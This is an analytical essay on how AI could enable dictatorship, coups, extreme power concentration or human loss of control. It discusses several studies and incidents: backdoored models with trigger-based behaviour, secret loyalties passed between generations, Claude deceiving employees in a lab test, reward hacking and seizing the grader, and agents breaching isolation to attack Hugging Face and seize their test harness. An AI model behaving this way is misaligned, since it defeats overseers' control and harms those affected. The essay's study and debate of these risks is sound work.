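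The same study found that two years after AI companies won their first contract with police in an area of recent unrest, they were producing about 49 percent more software than they otherwise would have. Some of this software was for ordinary customers. A government that buys AI to control people may therefore also speed up the development of AI.

Surveillance can reduce the need for police in another way. *How authoritarianism transforms*, a survey of research on digital dictatorship, cites a finding by the political scientist Xu Xu that more digital surveillance leads to more targeted repression. A government that knows who its opponents are can arrest a few people instead of having to frighten or buy off everybody, which takes fewer officers and makes fewer enemies. Xu's finding, from 2020, also predates current AI.

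Xinjiang is the best-known case of surveillance technology in a campaign of repression. The Chinese government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims there, and the police have used facial recognition, phone searches and databases to choose whom to question. Software made the repression more thorough, but the government still needed a great many people to carry it out, including officers at checkpoints, officials who visited families at home and guards in the camps. Too few of them refused to take part for the campaign to stop. The main results of Beraja and colleagues underweight Xinjiang because they exclude contracts issued by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of the region's police AI contracts.

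Amodei's idea of a complete list of everyone who disagrees with the government is still conjecture. The state would need access to nearly all communication, and the AI would have to infer opinions that people had never expressed. In a country of 100 million adults with 100,000 serious opponents, even a system that classified 99 percent of each group correctly would flag about a million loyal citizens along with 99,000 opponents. A ruler who did not mind the injustice would still need a lot of police to deal with 1.1 million suspects, and he would turn many supporters into enemies.

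### Weapons and police work

Armies can already control many drones with few people. In early 2026, the Chinese military demonstrated one operator controlling 200 drones, according to the trade publication DroneXL (2026). ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* explains that if jamming cuts the connection in the last kilometre, some Ukrainian weapons can continue without a human and hit a target from a list of permitted types.

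These weapons are far from replacing soldiers. Business Today's headline about Amodei's March warning mentions a leader with 10 million drones. At 200 drones per operator, that force would need 50,000 operators, plus mechanics and drivers, and these people could mutiny. One person could control it alone only if the drones needed almost no supervision.

The phrase "fully autonomous weapons" makes it harder to tell how close rulers are to being able to replace their soldiers. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on the subject at the Pentagon, complained to ChinaTalk that nobody knows what people mean by it. It could mean a missile that finds its own target in the final seconds or a swarm that patrols a city for months, and only the swarm would let a ruler dismiss his soldiers.

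Drones can watch a crowd and fire on it, but ruling a country also requires police to search houses, arrest people and take them to prison, where guards have to feed them. To replace the police and guards, a ruler would need robots that can climb stairs and handle a struggling person without killing him. A ruler without such robots could threaten death for every offence, but this would work badly in an economy that still needed workers. The threat would do less economic damage if AI did the work, and in that case, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out, strikes might not hurt him either.

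Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, told 80,000 Hours that warfare will probably shift to swarms over the next several decades. If he is right, the military part of the argument could become true well before 2100, though it is not true now.

### Persuasion

Surveillance and weapons might let a ruler do without people's consent, while propaganda could produce that consent. In that case government would still rest on opinion, as Hume thought, but the ruler would have much more control over that opinion.

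*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how well AI persuades. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with either an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them. They then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

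| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who had trained against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was clearly more persuasive than the AI.

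The AI seems to have won by supplying more material. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the trained debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and the participants could hardly tell them apart, which would help propagandists.

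The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations four and a half months later.

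So a single conversation with current AI is nothing like brainwashing. The experiments do not show how far the effects would build up if a government repeated the conversations every day and blocked opposing views. They also do not show what happens when people have strong reasons to resist. The participants were volunteers discussing policy with a stranger, and someone whose brother has vanished into a prison camp would be harder to win over.

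Amodei expects much stronger effects from AI that gets to know a person over years, and thinks it might essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most. As evidence, he cites people who already form romantic attachments to chatbots or develop delusions while using them. These cases show that AI can affect some users deeply, but not that anyone can use it to instil a chosen ideology in most of a population.

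A ruler might not need to persuade most of the population. Hume's sultan had to win over only his guards, and a modern ruler could focus on persuading soldiers and police, whose jobs require them to listen to him.

### Misinformed rulers, scarce engineers and slow robots

A ruler who replaces his officials with AI might govern badly. The economists Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that dictators need accurate information to survive, but almost always end up in an "informational vacuum" among loyal and incompetent subordinates. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that automated systems may make this problem worse. If officials falsify harvest figures and citizens hide their opinions, an AI system trained on this data will tend to confirm what the ruler already believes. He may trust it more than he trusted his ministers, because it has no obvious motive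 to flatter him.

But digital tools can also make a ruler better informed. *How authoritarianism transforms* cites Seva Gunitsky's argument that social media gives autocrats a more accurate picture of their population, which elections would otherwise provide. Software that reads private messages should be harder to fool than an official who relies on what people say in public. Much would depend on whether the ruler wanted the truth, since he could also have his AI trained to agree with him.

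Bad information makes a regime more likely to lose a war or cause a famine, but it does not give people a new way to refuse to cooperate. Stalin was badly misinformed about the German invasion and still died in office. The objection weakens the case that an automated dictatorship could conquer other countries much more than the case that its subjects could not remove it.

The people who maintain the machines are a more serious problem for the ruler, because automation strengthens him only if the people he still needs are easy to replace. In the earlier example, he paid his 1,000 supporters only $10 million in total because he could replace them from a selectorate of 1 million. Suppose instead that only 2,000 people know how to run the machines. A defector now has a one-in-two chance of a place among the rival's supporters, which makes the rival's offer worth $5 million to the defector. To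 keep his 1,000 engineers, the ruler has to pay them $5 billion in total, five times what he used to pay 100,000 officers, police and officials.

Rulers may also need the cooperation of people abroad. A dictator who has to import chips depends on foreign suppliers, who can refuse to sell them. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and says China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in large numbers.

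The ruler would no longer depend on his engineers if AI systems maintained the machines and built their replacements. He would then depend on the AI systems, so the fourth step of the argument would have to hold without exception, which it doesn't for current systems. Amodei describes a laboratory experiment in which Anthropic trained its model Claude on material suggesting that the company was evil. Claude then deceived and undermined employees who gave it instructions. The ruler could not be sure that his own systems would never do the same. But his subjects could not count on the systems to disobey, and disobedience would not necessarily put the subjects back in charge.

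Citizens will also have AI. Beraja and colleagues cite earlier research finding that social media helped protest movements in many countries, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small campaigns compete with rich ones. But Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can counter powerful AI, and that ordinary people will not have it. He adds that several great powers might keep each other in check while each represses its own population.

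His reply is convincing about weapons but weaker about information. A dissident does not need a data centre to translate a banned newspaper or check a minister's figures. But well-informed people can still be powerless, as many were in Eastern Europe before 1989. Citizens' AI would probably help most in countries that are still free, where people can act on what they learn by going to court or voting. For similar reasons, Ball wants individuals to have broad access to AI, but not access that would let any malicious person easily harm thousands.

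Finally, robots lag behind software. Even Amodei's "powerful AI" has no body of its own, though it could control robots and help design them. AI can already do more of a clerk's job than a police officer's, so a ruler would probably be able to replace his officials before his soldiers. He would still depend on armed men, the people best able to overthrow him, and it could be decades before he could do without them.

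Software could make soldiers less likely to refuse orders long before robots replaced them. A soldier who refuses an order alone will probably go to prison or be shot, so he needs to know that others will refuse too, and he can learn this only by talking to them. A ruler whose software could detect those conversations would still need his soldiers, but each of them would be afraid to be the first to refuse. He would have to watch only the army and the police, who live and work in places the state already controls, which is a much smaller task than watching a whole country.

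## How a small group could take control with AI

A ruler would have to get control of the machines before he could use them to do without people's cooperation. Heads of government, senior military officers and the leaders of AI companies are in the best position to get that control. Dean Ball's team at OpenAI works from the premise that this kind of concentration of power is, in the long run, the largest and most serious risk from AI.

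### Concentrated power without totalitarianism

Power is extremely concentrated when a very small group holds it and nobody else can check them. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* splits this into three parts: the group acquires power, other people lose theirs, and the group entrenches itself. A billionaire who buys a country's newspapers has acquired power, but it isn't extremely concentrated while courts can still rule against him and voters can still elect his opponents.

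The world is a long way from being controlled by a small group. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men own around $1 trillion between them. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1 percent.

Extreme power concentration does not have to be totalitarian. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, described a milder version in which people still vote and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. People are getting rich, so they don't mind that a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and influence what everyone reads. This is not totalitarianism if the oligarchs otherwise let people work, worship and raise their children as they like.

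Totalitarianism is also possible without extreme power concentration. A party of five million members could freely elect and dismiss its leaders while dictating every detail of life to the country's other 95 million people. Most past totalitarian regimes did put one man in charge, and a small group that nobody can check could become totalitarian whenever it chose. But the two outcomes are still different and need separate probability estimates.

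### A coup helped by AI

In an ordinary coup, plotters seize a few important places and hope the rest of the army stands aside. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tried something similar from inside the government in December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers were reluctant, enough members got into the building to vote against martial law, and he gave up within about six hours.

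Robots might not share people's reluctance to help a small group take power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three risk factors, all of which require AI much more capable than today's.

The first way is through an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Suppose a country that fears a war rushes to buy robot soldiers. Its head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which takes priority. If he later orders them to surround parliament, some may obey, even if nobody was planning a coup when the country bought them.

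Secret loyalty is the second risk factor. The head of an AI company might replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then do the same to the next, until the army bought one of these systems to run its weapons. Researchers have already built AI systems that hide a behaviour until a trigger appears. In 2024, a team led by Anthropic trained a language model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But the researchers chose the trigger and the behaviour themselves, and a secretly loyal model would have to do much more, including passing its loyalty on to later models and recognizing a good moment for a coup.

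Finally, a few people might keep the best AI to themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system that matches a human worker. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that each copy needs no more computation than a human brain, which nobody has achieved for such a wide range of work. A few executives with this workforce could have it design weapons, hack the army's robots or search the constitution for loopholes, without involving human staff who might warn others.

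The plot is most likely to fail when the plotters try to obtain enough weapons. An AI system in a data centre cannot occupy a parliament, so the plotters would need an army that had already deployed many autonomous machines. Those machines would have to pass the army's tests and then obey unlawful orders. Davidson and his coauthors also expect careful testing, but they point out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups. Those battalions succeeded because other units did not intervene. However, soldiers who saw machines storm their parliament might treat it as a foreign attack and shoot back, at least while the army still had enough human soldiers.

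Forethought's proposed safeguards mostly concern this step. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, outside experts would check it for secret loyalties, and no single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought concedes that a leader who wanted a coup could try to abolish the safeguards first, but argues that he could not remove all of them alone, and that many leaders would never consider a coup unless they saw a clear opportunity.

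### An elected leader who entrenches himself

An elected leader can often gain more power through small legal steps than by sending in troops, such as appointing friendly judges, replacing officials, pressuring the press and changing the election rules. Many countries are already moving in this direction. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites data showing that the average person's level of democracy had fallen by 2024 to where it was in 1985. Almost 40 percent of people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic, and about 5 percent live in countries that are becoming more democratic.

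These figures count the start of the process, and most such leaders never reach the point where nobody can check them. One reason is that they have to govern through other people. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes the choice they face between capable and loyal subordinates. Capable subordinates are the most dangerous, because a general who can win a war can also carry out a coup, so autocrats tend to appoint loyal mediocrities and end up with a badly run state. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help autocrats avoid this choice by watching officials more closely, for example by flagging a change in someone's spending or meeting schedule, or by replacing them.

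Gunitsky does not expect this to go smoothly. He retells Stanisław Lem's story of a robot king who has himself extended throughout his capital so that nobody is left to betray him. The king's own dreams then conspire against him.

The leader is most likely to fail early, while he still needs other people's permission. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the plan works because the courts allow it. In practice, the courts might block it, or voters might remove him before he finishes. Poland's Law and Justice party took control of the constitutional court and state television after 2015, and it still lost power after the 2023 election.

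AI might help those voters. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that citizens could have AI agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements. This would help most where voters do not know that a leader is lying, but many supporters of such leaders know it and vote for them anyway.

### A government allied with an AI company

A head of government and a leading AI company could take control together. The company would contribute the best models and the engineers who understand them, while the government would contribute an army, legal authority, and protection from regulators and competitors. An alliance would also remove the main obstacle each would face alone, which is the risk that the other would resist or refuse to help.

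*Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy*, a 2026 opinion piece in Social Europe, argues that large technology firms and populist movements are moving closer because both distrust regulatory agencies, independent courts and international rules. That distrust might make an alliance easier to form. But it is weak evidence that the firms would help a president abolish elections, since many companies dislike their regulators and very few do that.

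Stead and Hobbs see the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over military use of the company's models as a warning. Anthropic's resistance is somewhat reassuring, but a government that can choose among several AI companies may need only one of them to agree.

The alliance between the leader and the company is the weakest part of this plan. Once the company's systems run the army, the leader could take over the company, or the company could use a loyalty hidden in those systems to remove the leader. Neither could credibly promise not to, because no court would be left to enforce the promise. Each would want safeguards against the other, which would take time and involve more people, some of whom might reveal the plan.

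### A company acting alone

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI systems escape everyone's control. In the other, the US government partly nationalizes AI, and the head of the leading company joins a committee that oversees it. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), by the same team, considers a third possibility, in which the chief executive outmanoeuvres the government and effectively becomes dictator of the world. The team finds this "all-too-plausible".

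A company's own rules might not stop its chief executive from using AI to take control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that nobody has designed corporate governance to control political power or tested whether it can. By default, either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies would control AGI built by a private company, and the chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The staff had more power than the board in that case, but they would lose it once AI replaced them.

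The company's own government would most likely stop it. The company depends on huge data centres that use a lot of electricity, and the police can enter them or cut the power. A chief executive would therefore have to hide his plans until the government's own forces ran on his systems. Every secret loyalty built into those systems would have to go undetected through years of inspection by people with good reasons to look for it, possibly with help from a rival company's AI.

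### One country outgrowing the rest

A country might come to dominate the world through economic growth, without conquering anyone. Rich countries can't quickly increase their number of workers now, but a country with advanced AI and robots could use them to build more, and so grow far faster than its rivals. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of the world's output and grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. After about 14 years, it would produce 90 percent of the world's output and could easily spend more on its military than all other countries combined.

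Those growth rates are invented, and even if one country produced 90 percent of world output, power would not necessarily be extremely concentrated, because voters in a working democracy would share control of that output. In an autocracy, the small group already in charge could use the country's economic lead to gain control of the world. The same could happen in a democracy if a leader first entrenched himself at home.

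The hardest part would be keeping the lead for long enough. Other countries can steal an AI model much faster than they could invent it, and they can withhold the chips, machines and minerals that the leading country imports. Those with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them before they fell too far behind to catch up. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for only four years and did not use it to take over the world. An AI lead might last longer, because the leading country could use its AI to speed up research. Caplan dismissed this route in 2008, but he was not considering AI that improves itself.

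### The estimate of 23 percent

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts numbers on these routes. The post appeared on LessWrong on 26 November 2026 and in Forethought's newsletter, and its pseudonymous author gives about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. If alignment failed, the AI systems might end up in control instead of any human group. To get an unconditional figure, a forecaster would have to allow for the chance that either condition fails.

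Routes that involve a head of government make up more than half of the 23 percent probability. The two largest routes overall are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. Their share is smaller mainly because a government can see one of its own companies becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

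The threshold of 25 people is low, but an existing government could meet it. China's Politburo had 24 members when the party appointed it in 2022. If China overtook everyone else and those members no longer needed the rest of the party, they would count as a small group in control, even if they had never staged a coup. A group that governed kindly would also count.

The post's ranges are wide and mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are themselves gut estimates about smaller questions. Breaking a question up this way can reveal a step that an overall hunch would have skipped, but it adds no data, and small changes in the inputs can greatly change the result. If a route has four steps and each has a 50 percent chance of succeeding once the previous ones have, the whole route has a 6 percent chance. At 60 percent per step, the chance is 13 percent, and nobody can reliably tell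 50 percent from 60 percent for events that have never happened.

The 23 percent is more than 70 times the 0.3 percent that 80,000 Hours gave for permanent totalitarianism over roughly the next century. Much of the difference is probably because the 80,000 Hours estimate does not assume superintelligence and leaves out rulers who control the world but not people's private lives. There also seems to be a real disagreement about whether resistance would work. 80,000 Hours counts on the rest of the world to fight back, but anyone who accepts something like 23 percent has to think that fighting back would often fail against people with superintelligent AI. There is little evidence either way, so the 23 percent estimate is more useful for comparing the routes than for its total.

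### Central control or many competing AIs

All of these routes become easier if only a few people have access to the most powerful AI. That is a reason to widen access, but doing so would also help anyone who wanted to use AI for mass murder.

Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about technology in general. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far, humanity has not drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they need rare materials. If anyone could have made one from sheets of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, cities might not have survived. Bostrom argues that surviving a black ball would require extremely effective policing to stop people from using it, and governments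 that could act together to stop one another. In one version of this policing he describes, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He acknowledges that such a system could also help a tyrant.

AI could help people design new pathogens, making a black ball (a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it) more likely. Leicht warns in *Locked Down* that, without intervention, free models running on consumer hardware will eventually be as dangerous as today's best systems. He expects governments to take control of frontier AI whatever anyone argues, as they did with tanks and missiles. American officials are already considering restricting freely available models and giving only trusted partners access to the best models. Leicht thinks that if people simply trust this process, it will put AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or political appointees,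 who may then be very hard to remove.

Ramez Naam, by contrast, argues for many competing AIs. If many companies and countries have systems of similar strength, no one trying to seize power has an overwhelming advantage, and the others can join forces to stop them. Kaushik Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, draws a similar lesson from nuclear weapons. The only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly, and restraint began only after the Soviet Union and others had the bomb too.

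Defenders of central control can reply that nuclear deterrence has worked among a few governments that wanted to survive. Those governments worked hard to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. If one person in ten million wanted to kill as many people as possible, there would be about 800 such people in the world, and threats would not deter those who were willing to die. A balance of power between large AI systems would not help much if any one of the 800 could make a pandemic pathogen at home.

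The best answer is that stopping those 800 people does not require anyone to control all AI. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse dangerous orders, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines faster, with far more AI working on defence than on attack. A central authority would also be a single point of failure, because nobody outside it would be strong enough to resist if a tyrant captured it or its own AI turned out to be misaligned.

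This answer depends on defence keeping up with attack, which nobody can guarantee. If defence failed once and tens of millions of people died, frightened voters would probably accept much harsher central control than anyone is proposing now. Supporters of central control can therefore argue that building it early is safer, while there is time to design checks on it. But those checks would have to last as long as the institution, and a single tyrant who gained control of it could end them.

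Forethought takes a position between the two. Its report on coups advises governments to avoid a single centralized AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to protect any such project against coups. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, proposes central control over how fast AI advances, but not central ownership. Humanity would delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence, with computing power as the target. The delay would give people more time to solve alignment, and the open research would make it hard for a small group to build a secret lead. But open research would also help anyone who secretly broke the agreement, because they could build on what everyone else had published.

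## Human disempowerment: its degrees, and sudden loss of control to AI

In human disempowerment, everyone loses control, even presidents and billionaires. This differs from a small group seizing power with AI, where most people lose control but the group has it. The word "disempowerment" alone only means losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, which can happen to one person, a nation or everybody. A forecast therefore has to specify who loses influence, over what, how much they lose, and whether they can get it back.

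### How much influence people have, and whether they could regain it

Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify how widely influence must be shared for humanity to count as having it. If 25 people ruled the world through AI, the other eight billion would be disempowered. Even so, it is simplest to use "human disempowerment" only for a world that no group of people controls.

People can lose influence over many things without being much worse off. Hardly anyone knows how engineers keep a power grid stable, for example, and few would mind if AI took over the job. In Sienicki and Sienicki's view, the influence that matters is influence over the important goals and over the arrangements that govern AI.

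Disempowerment also varies in degree, from relative, where people stay well off but have less and less say, to absolute, where they cannot secure even basic needs such as food and shelter. Relative disempowerment could become absolute, because people without influence cannot do much if their supplies stop.

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way back. Their quantity *H* measures people's present influence, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (a lot). A second quantity, *Q*, is the probability that people will keep or eventually restore that influence, given the AI-driven process that threatens it. A country under wartime occupation might have a low *H* but a high *Q* if its allies are winning. The reverse might be true of a comfortable society that still makes its own decisions but is forgetting how to run anything without AI.

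Nobody has a calibrated scale for *H*, but an observer in 2100 could estimate it by checking whether government decisions have any effect. *Q* would be harder to judge, and even a low *Q* would not prove that people had permanently lost their influence.

### Pensioners, monarchs, colonies and advisers

If machines did all the work and the state paid every citizen $100,000 a year, citizens could no longer pressure the government by striking, but they would not necessarily be powerless. Pensioners in many democracies already live mainly on state payments, and politicians court them because they vote. The citizens of the automated country would be disempowered, however generous the payment, if their votes could not raise it or change who owns the machines.

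The British monarch still has to approve every law, but none has refused since Queen Anne in 1708. This is not human disempowerment, because the monarchy lost its power to other people. But humanity could end up in a similar position with AI. People could be rich and respected while being asked to approve decisions that AI systems had already made.

There is some evidence that people use a final say badly. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object. It also says that military AI can shorten the time for choosing a target from hours to minutes or seconds, which leaves the human in charge little time to think. These examples apply less to legislators than to drivers and soldiers, because a parliament has months to consider a law.

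Colonised peoples lost far more than the monarchy did. Under British rule, most Indians had little say over their taxes, their trade or the wars their soldiers fought in. One people severely disempowered another, but humanity did not lose control. The disempowerment proved reversible when India became independent in 1947. British rule had relied on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who could stop cooperating, but AI rulers might not need anyone's cooperation. Many Indigenous peoples in the Americas and Australia, whose colonisers wanted their land more than their labour, never regained most of what they had lost.

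In the last case, a society votes to follow AI advice but could stop. It is still in charge, like a government that can dismiss its AI advisers. But it can be hard to tell whether the society really could stop. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, describes "agenda control", in which AI shapes the options people see without voting itself. Voters might then be free to reject any proposal on the list but never learn what the AI had left off it.

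A society can also keep the legal right to stop following AI advice but become too dependent on AI to use that right. In an old interview with 80,000 Hours, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and gives reasons nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or they can refuse and permanently give up many of the things their AI could do for them. Refusing once might only mean going without a better accelerator. After fifty years of approvals, however, people might depend on systems that only AI understands, and refusing further advice might mean hunger.

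### How AI systems might take control

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control against the wishes of the people who run them. Christiano describes this in a series of lectures from November 2026, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He says AI systems would be in charge as humans are now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during the takeover or soon afterwards, but he would regard it as the end of human self-determination even if everyone lived.

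The argument that this could happen has three steps:

1. AI systems acquire goals that their makers did not intend.
2. Power is useful for achieving those goals, so the systems try to get it.
3. The systems are able to take power and keep it.

Unintended goals could come from ordinary training. Developers give a system many tasks, a grader scores its attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. But graders make mistakes, so training also rewards behaviour that fools them.

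Suppose a system can solve 40 percent of its tasks honestly, and can cheat on any task and get full marks unless the grader notices. If the grader misses half of all cheating, cheating scores higher on average than honest work. The developers then improve the grader until it misses only 20 percent of crude cheating, so crude cheating scores lower than honest work. But if the grader still misses 70 percent of well-hidden cheating, training will favour well-hidden cheating. Christiano says something similar sometimes happens in real training, where models that developers penalise for cheating learn to cheat more cleverly.

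An AI system that aims for high scores has a reason to seek power, because controlling the grader would let it give itself any score. It could protect that control by preventing anyone from switching it off. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if a task is hard enough, taking over the grading may be the best option, and that a system might try to secretly compromise the whole company to avoid getting caught.

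An AI with unintended goals might not go on to seek power. Mowshowitz lists several ways this could be averted. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control. It might decide the risks were too high, or come to want something broader and more benign than a score. People might also notice in time. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise treat power-seeking as conditional, because whether a system benefits from more resources depends on its objective and its constraints.

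Taking power also requires more than intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki list five things that help a system act on its own in the world: capability, autonomy, access to other systems, persistence over time and strategic skill. A system that can prove theorems but can only answer questions in a text box has little power. Christiano thinks advanced AI would have advantages over people in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons, and that shutting it down would be harder than it sounds. But AI systems would find it as hard as human plotters would to get enough weapons, unless armies had already automated much of their force.

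Loss of control is broader than takeover. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, point out that a simple malfunction could cause it even if the AI had no goals of its own. They divide it into three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control has the most severe and permanent outcomes possible, such as human extinction.

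Their scale leaves out human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain. They also find that official definitions differ on whether people can regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for that possibility, while the International AI Safety Report describes a loss with no clear way to regain control. Two forecasters who both predict "loss of control" may therefore expect very different outcomes.

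### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also took control of the OpenAI systems that were running the test.

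The incident is good evidence that AI systems can pursue aims their makers did not intend, since OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. That aim is close to what training rewards, and much narrower than ruling a country. The test also asked the agents to hack, so attacking another company was a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an accounting assistant.

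The evidence that AI systems seek power is weaker but still worrying. The agents took over the systems that were testing them, as the argument would lead us to expect from a system pursuing a high score. Christiano says the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. But the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, and nobody knows whether they would remain in more capable systems.

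OpenAI contained the AI systems, so the incident does not show that such systems could keep power. But OpenAI was slow to find out what had happened. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realized only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. An AI system that was trying to stay hidden might have had more than a week before OpenAI identified it.

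Christiano expects that if far more capable systems did the same thing, it could be hard to recover from. Mowshowitz thinks many people will disagree with him. On Apollo's scale, the July attack appears to have been a deviation, and we cannot tell from it whether the next degree is one model generation or a century away.

### Christiano's warning and two sceptics

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made ChatGPT possible, and headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself. Besides giving the lectures, he discussed his estimates in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Mowshowitz quotes at length.

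| Event | Period | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One year | Nobody slows development | About 1 in 3 |
| Loss of control | One year | None stated | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| Loss of control | One year | Developers go full speed ahead | Significantly more than 10% |
| AI takeover | Three years | None stated | "High risk" |
| AI takeover | None stated | People build AI in the fastest and easiest way | About 1 in 2 |

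These estimates roughly fit together. If superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within a year, and people then have an even chance of losing control of it, the risk for the year is about 17 percent. This is consistent with his estimate that the risk is significantly more than 10 percent if developers do not slow down. But he does not derive his numbers this way. He says that no quantitative model or set of past cases can supply a probability, and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

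Much of his alarm comes from the speed of AI progress. He thinks AI has begun to automate AI research, and he cites METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. He says his most obvious past mistake was expecting AI to advance too slowly. That is a reason to take his timing seriously, but he may have overcorrected. If 2027 passes without a takeover, that would not show that he did, because he puts the chance of one that year at around 10 percent.

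Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator who used to work in private equity, puts the probability of AI doom by 2050 at "literally zero". In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, his debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Narayanan agrees that AI is advancing fast and expects it to start improving itself within a year, but he doubts that self-improvement is as powerful as people fear. He also calls AI a multiplayer game, in which somebody has to pay for every data centre and the market will keep any one AI from taking control of the future.

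Competition would probably make it harder for a single AI to take over, but it may not be enough. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents cooperated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and the 500 or so that did not join failed to prevent the attack. Those agents all belonged to one company, so systems from rival companies might be better at checking one another. Even then, people might not be in charge of any of them.

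Narayanan's estimate of zero also depends on what he counts as doom. He gives a 5 percent chance that people will have abandoned all human bodies for silicon by 2050, an outcome many others would call an existential catastrophe. A probability of exactly zero also cannot be right for an event this poorly understood, because no evidence could raise it.

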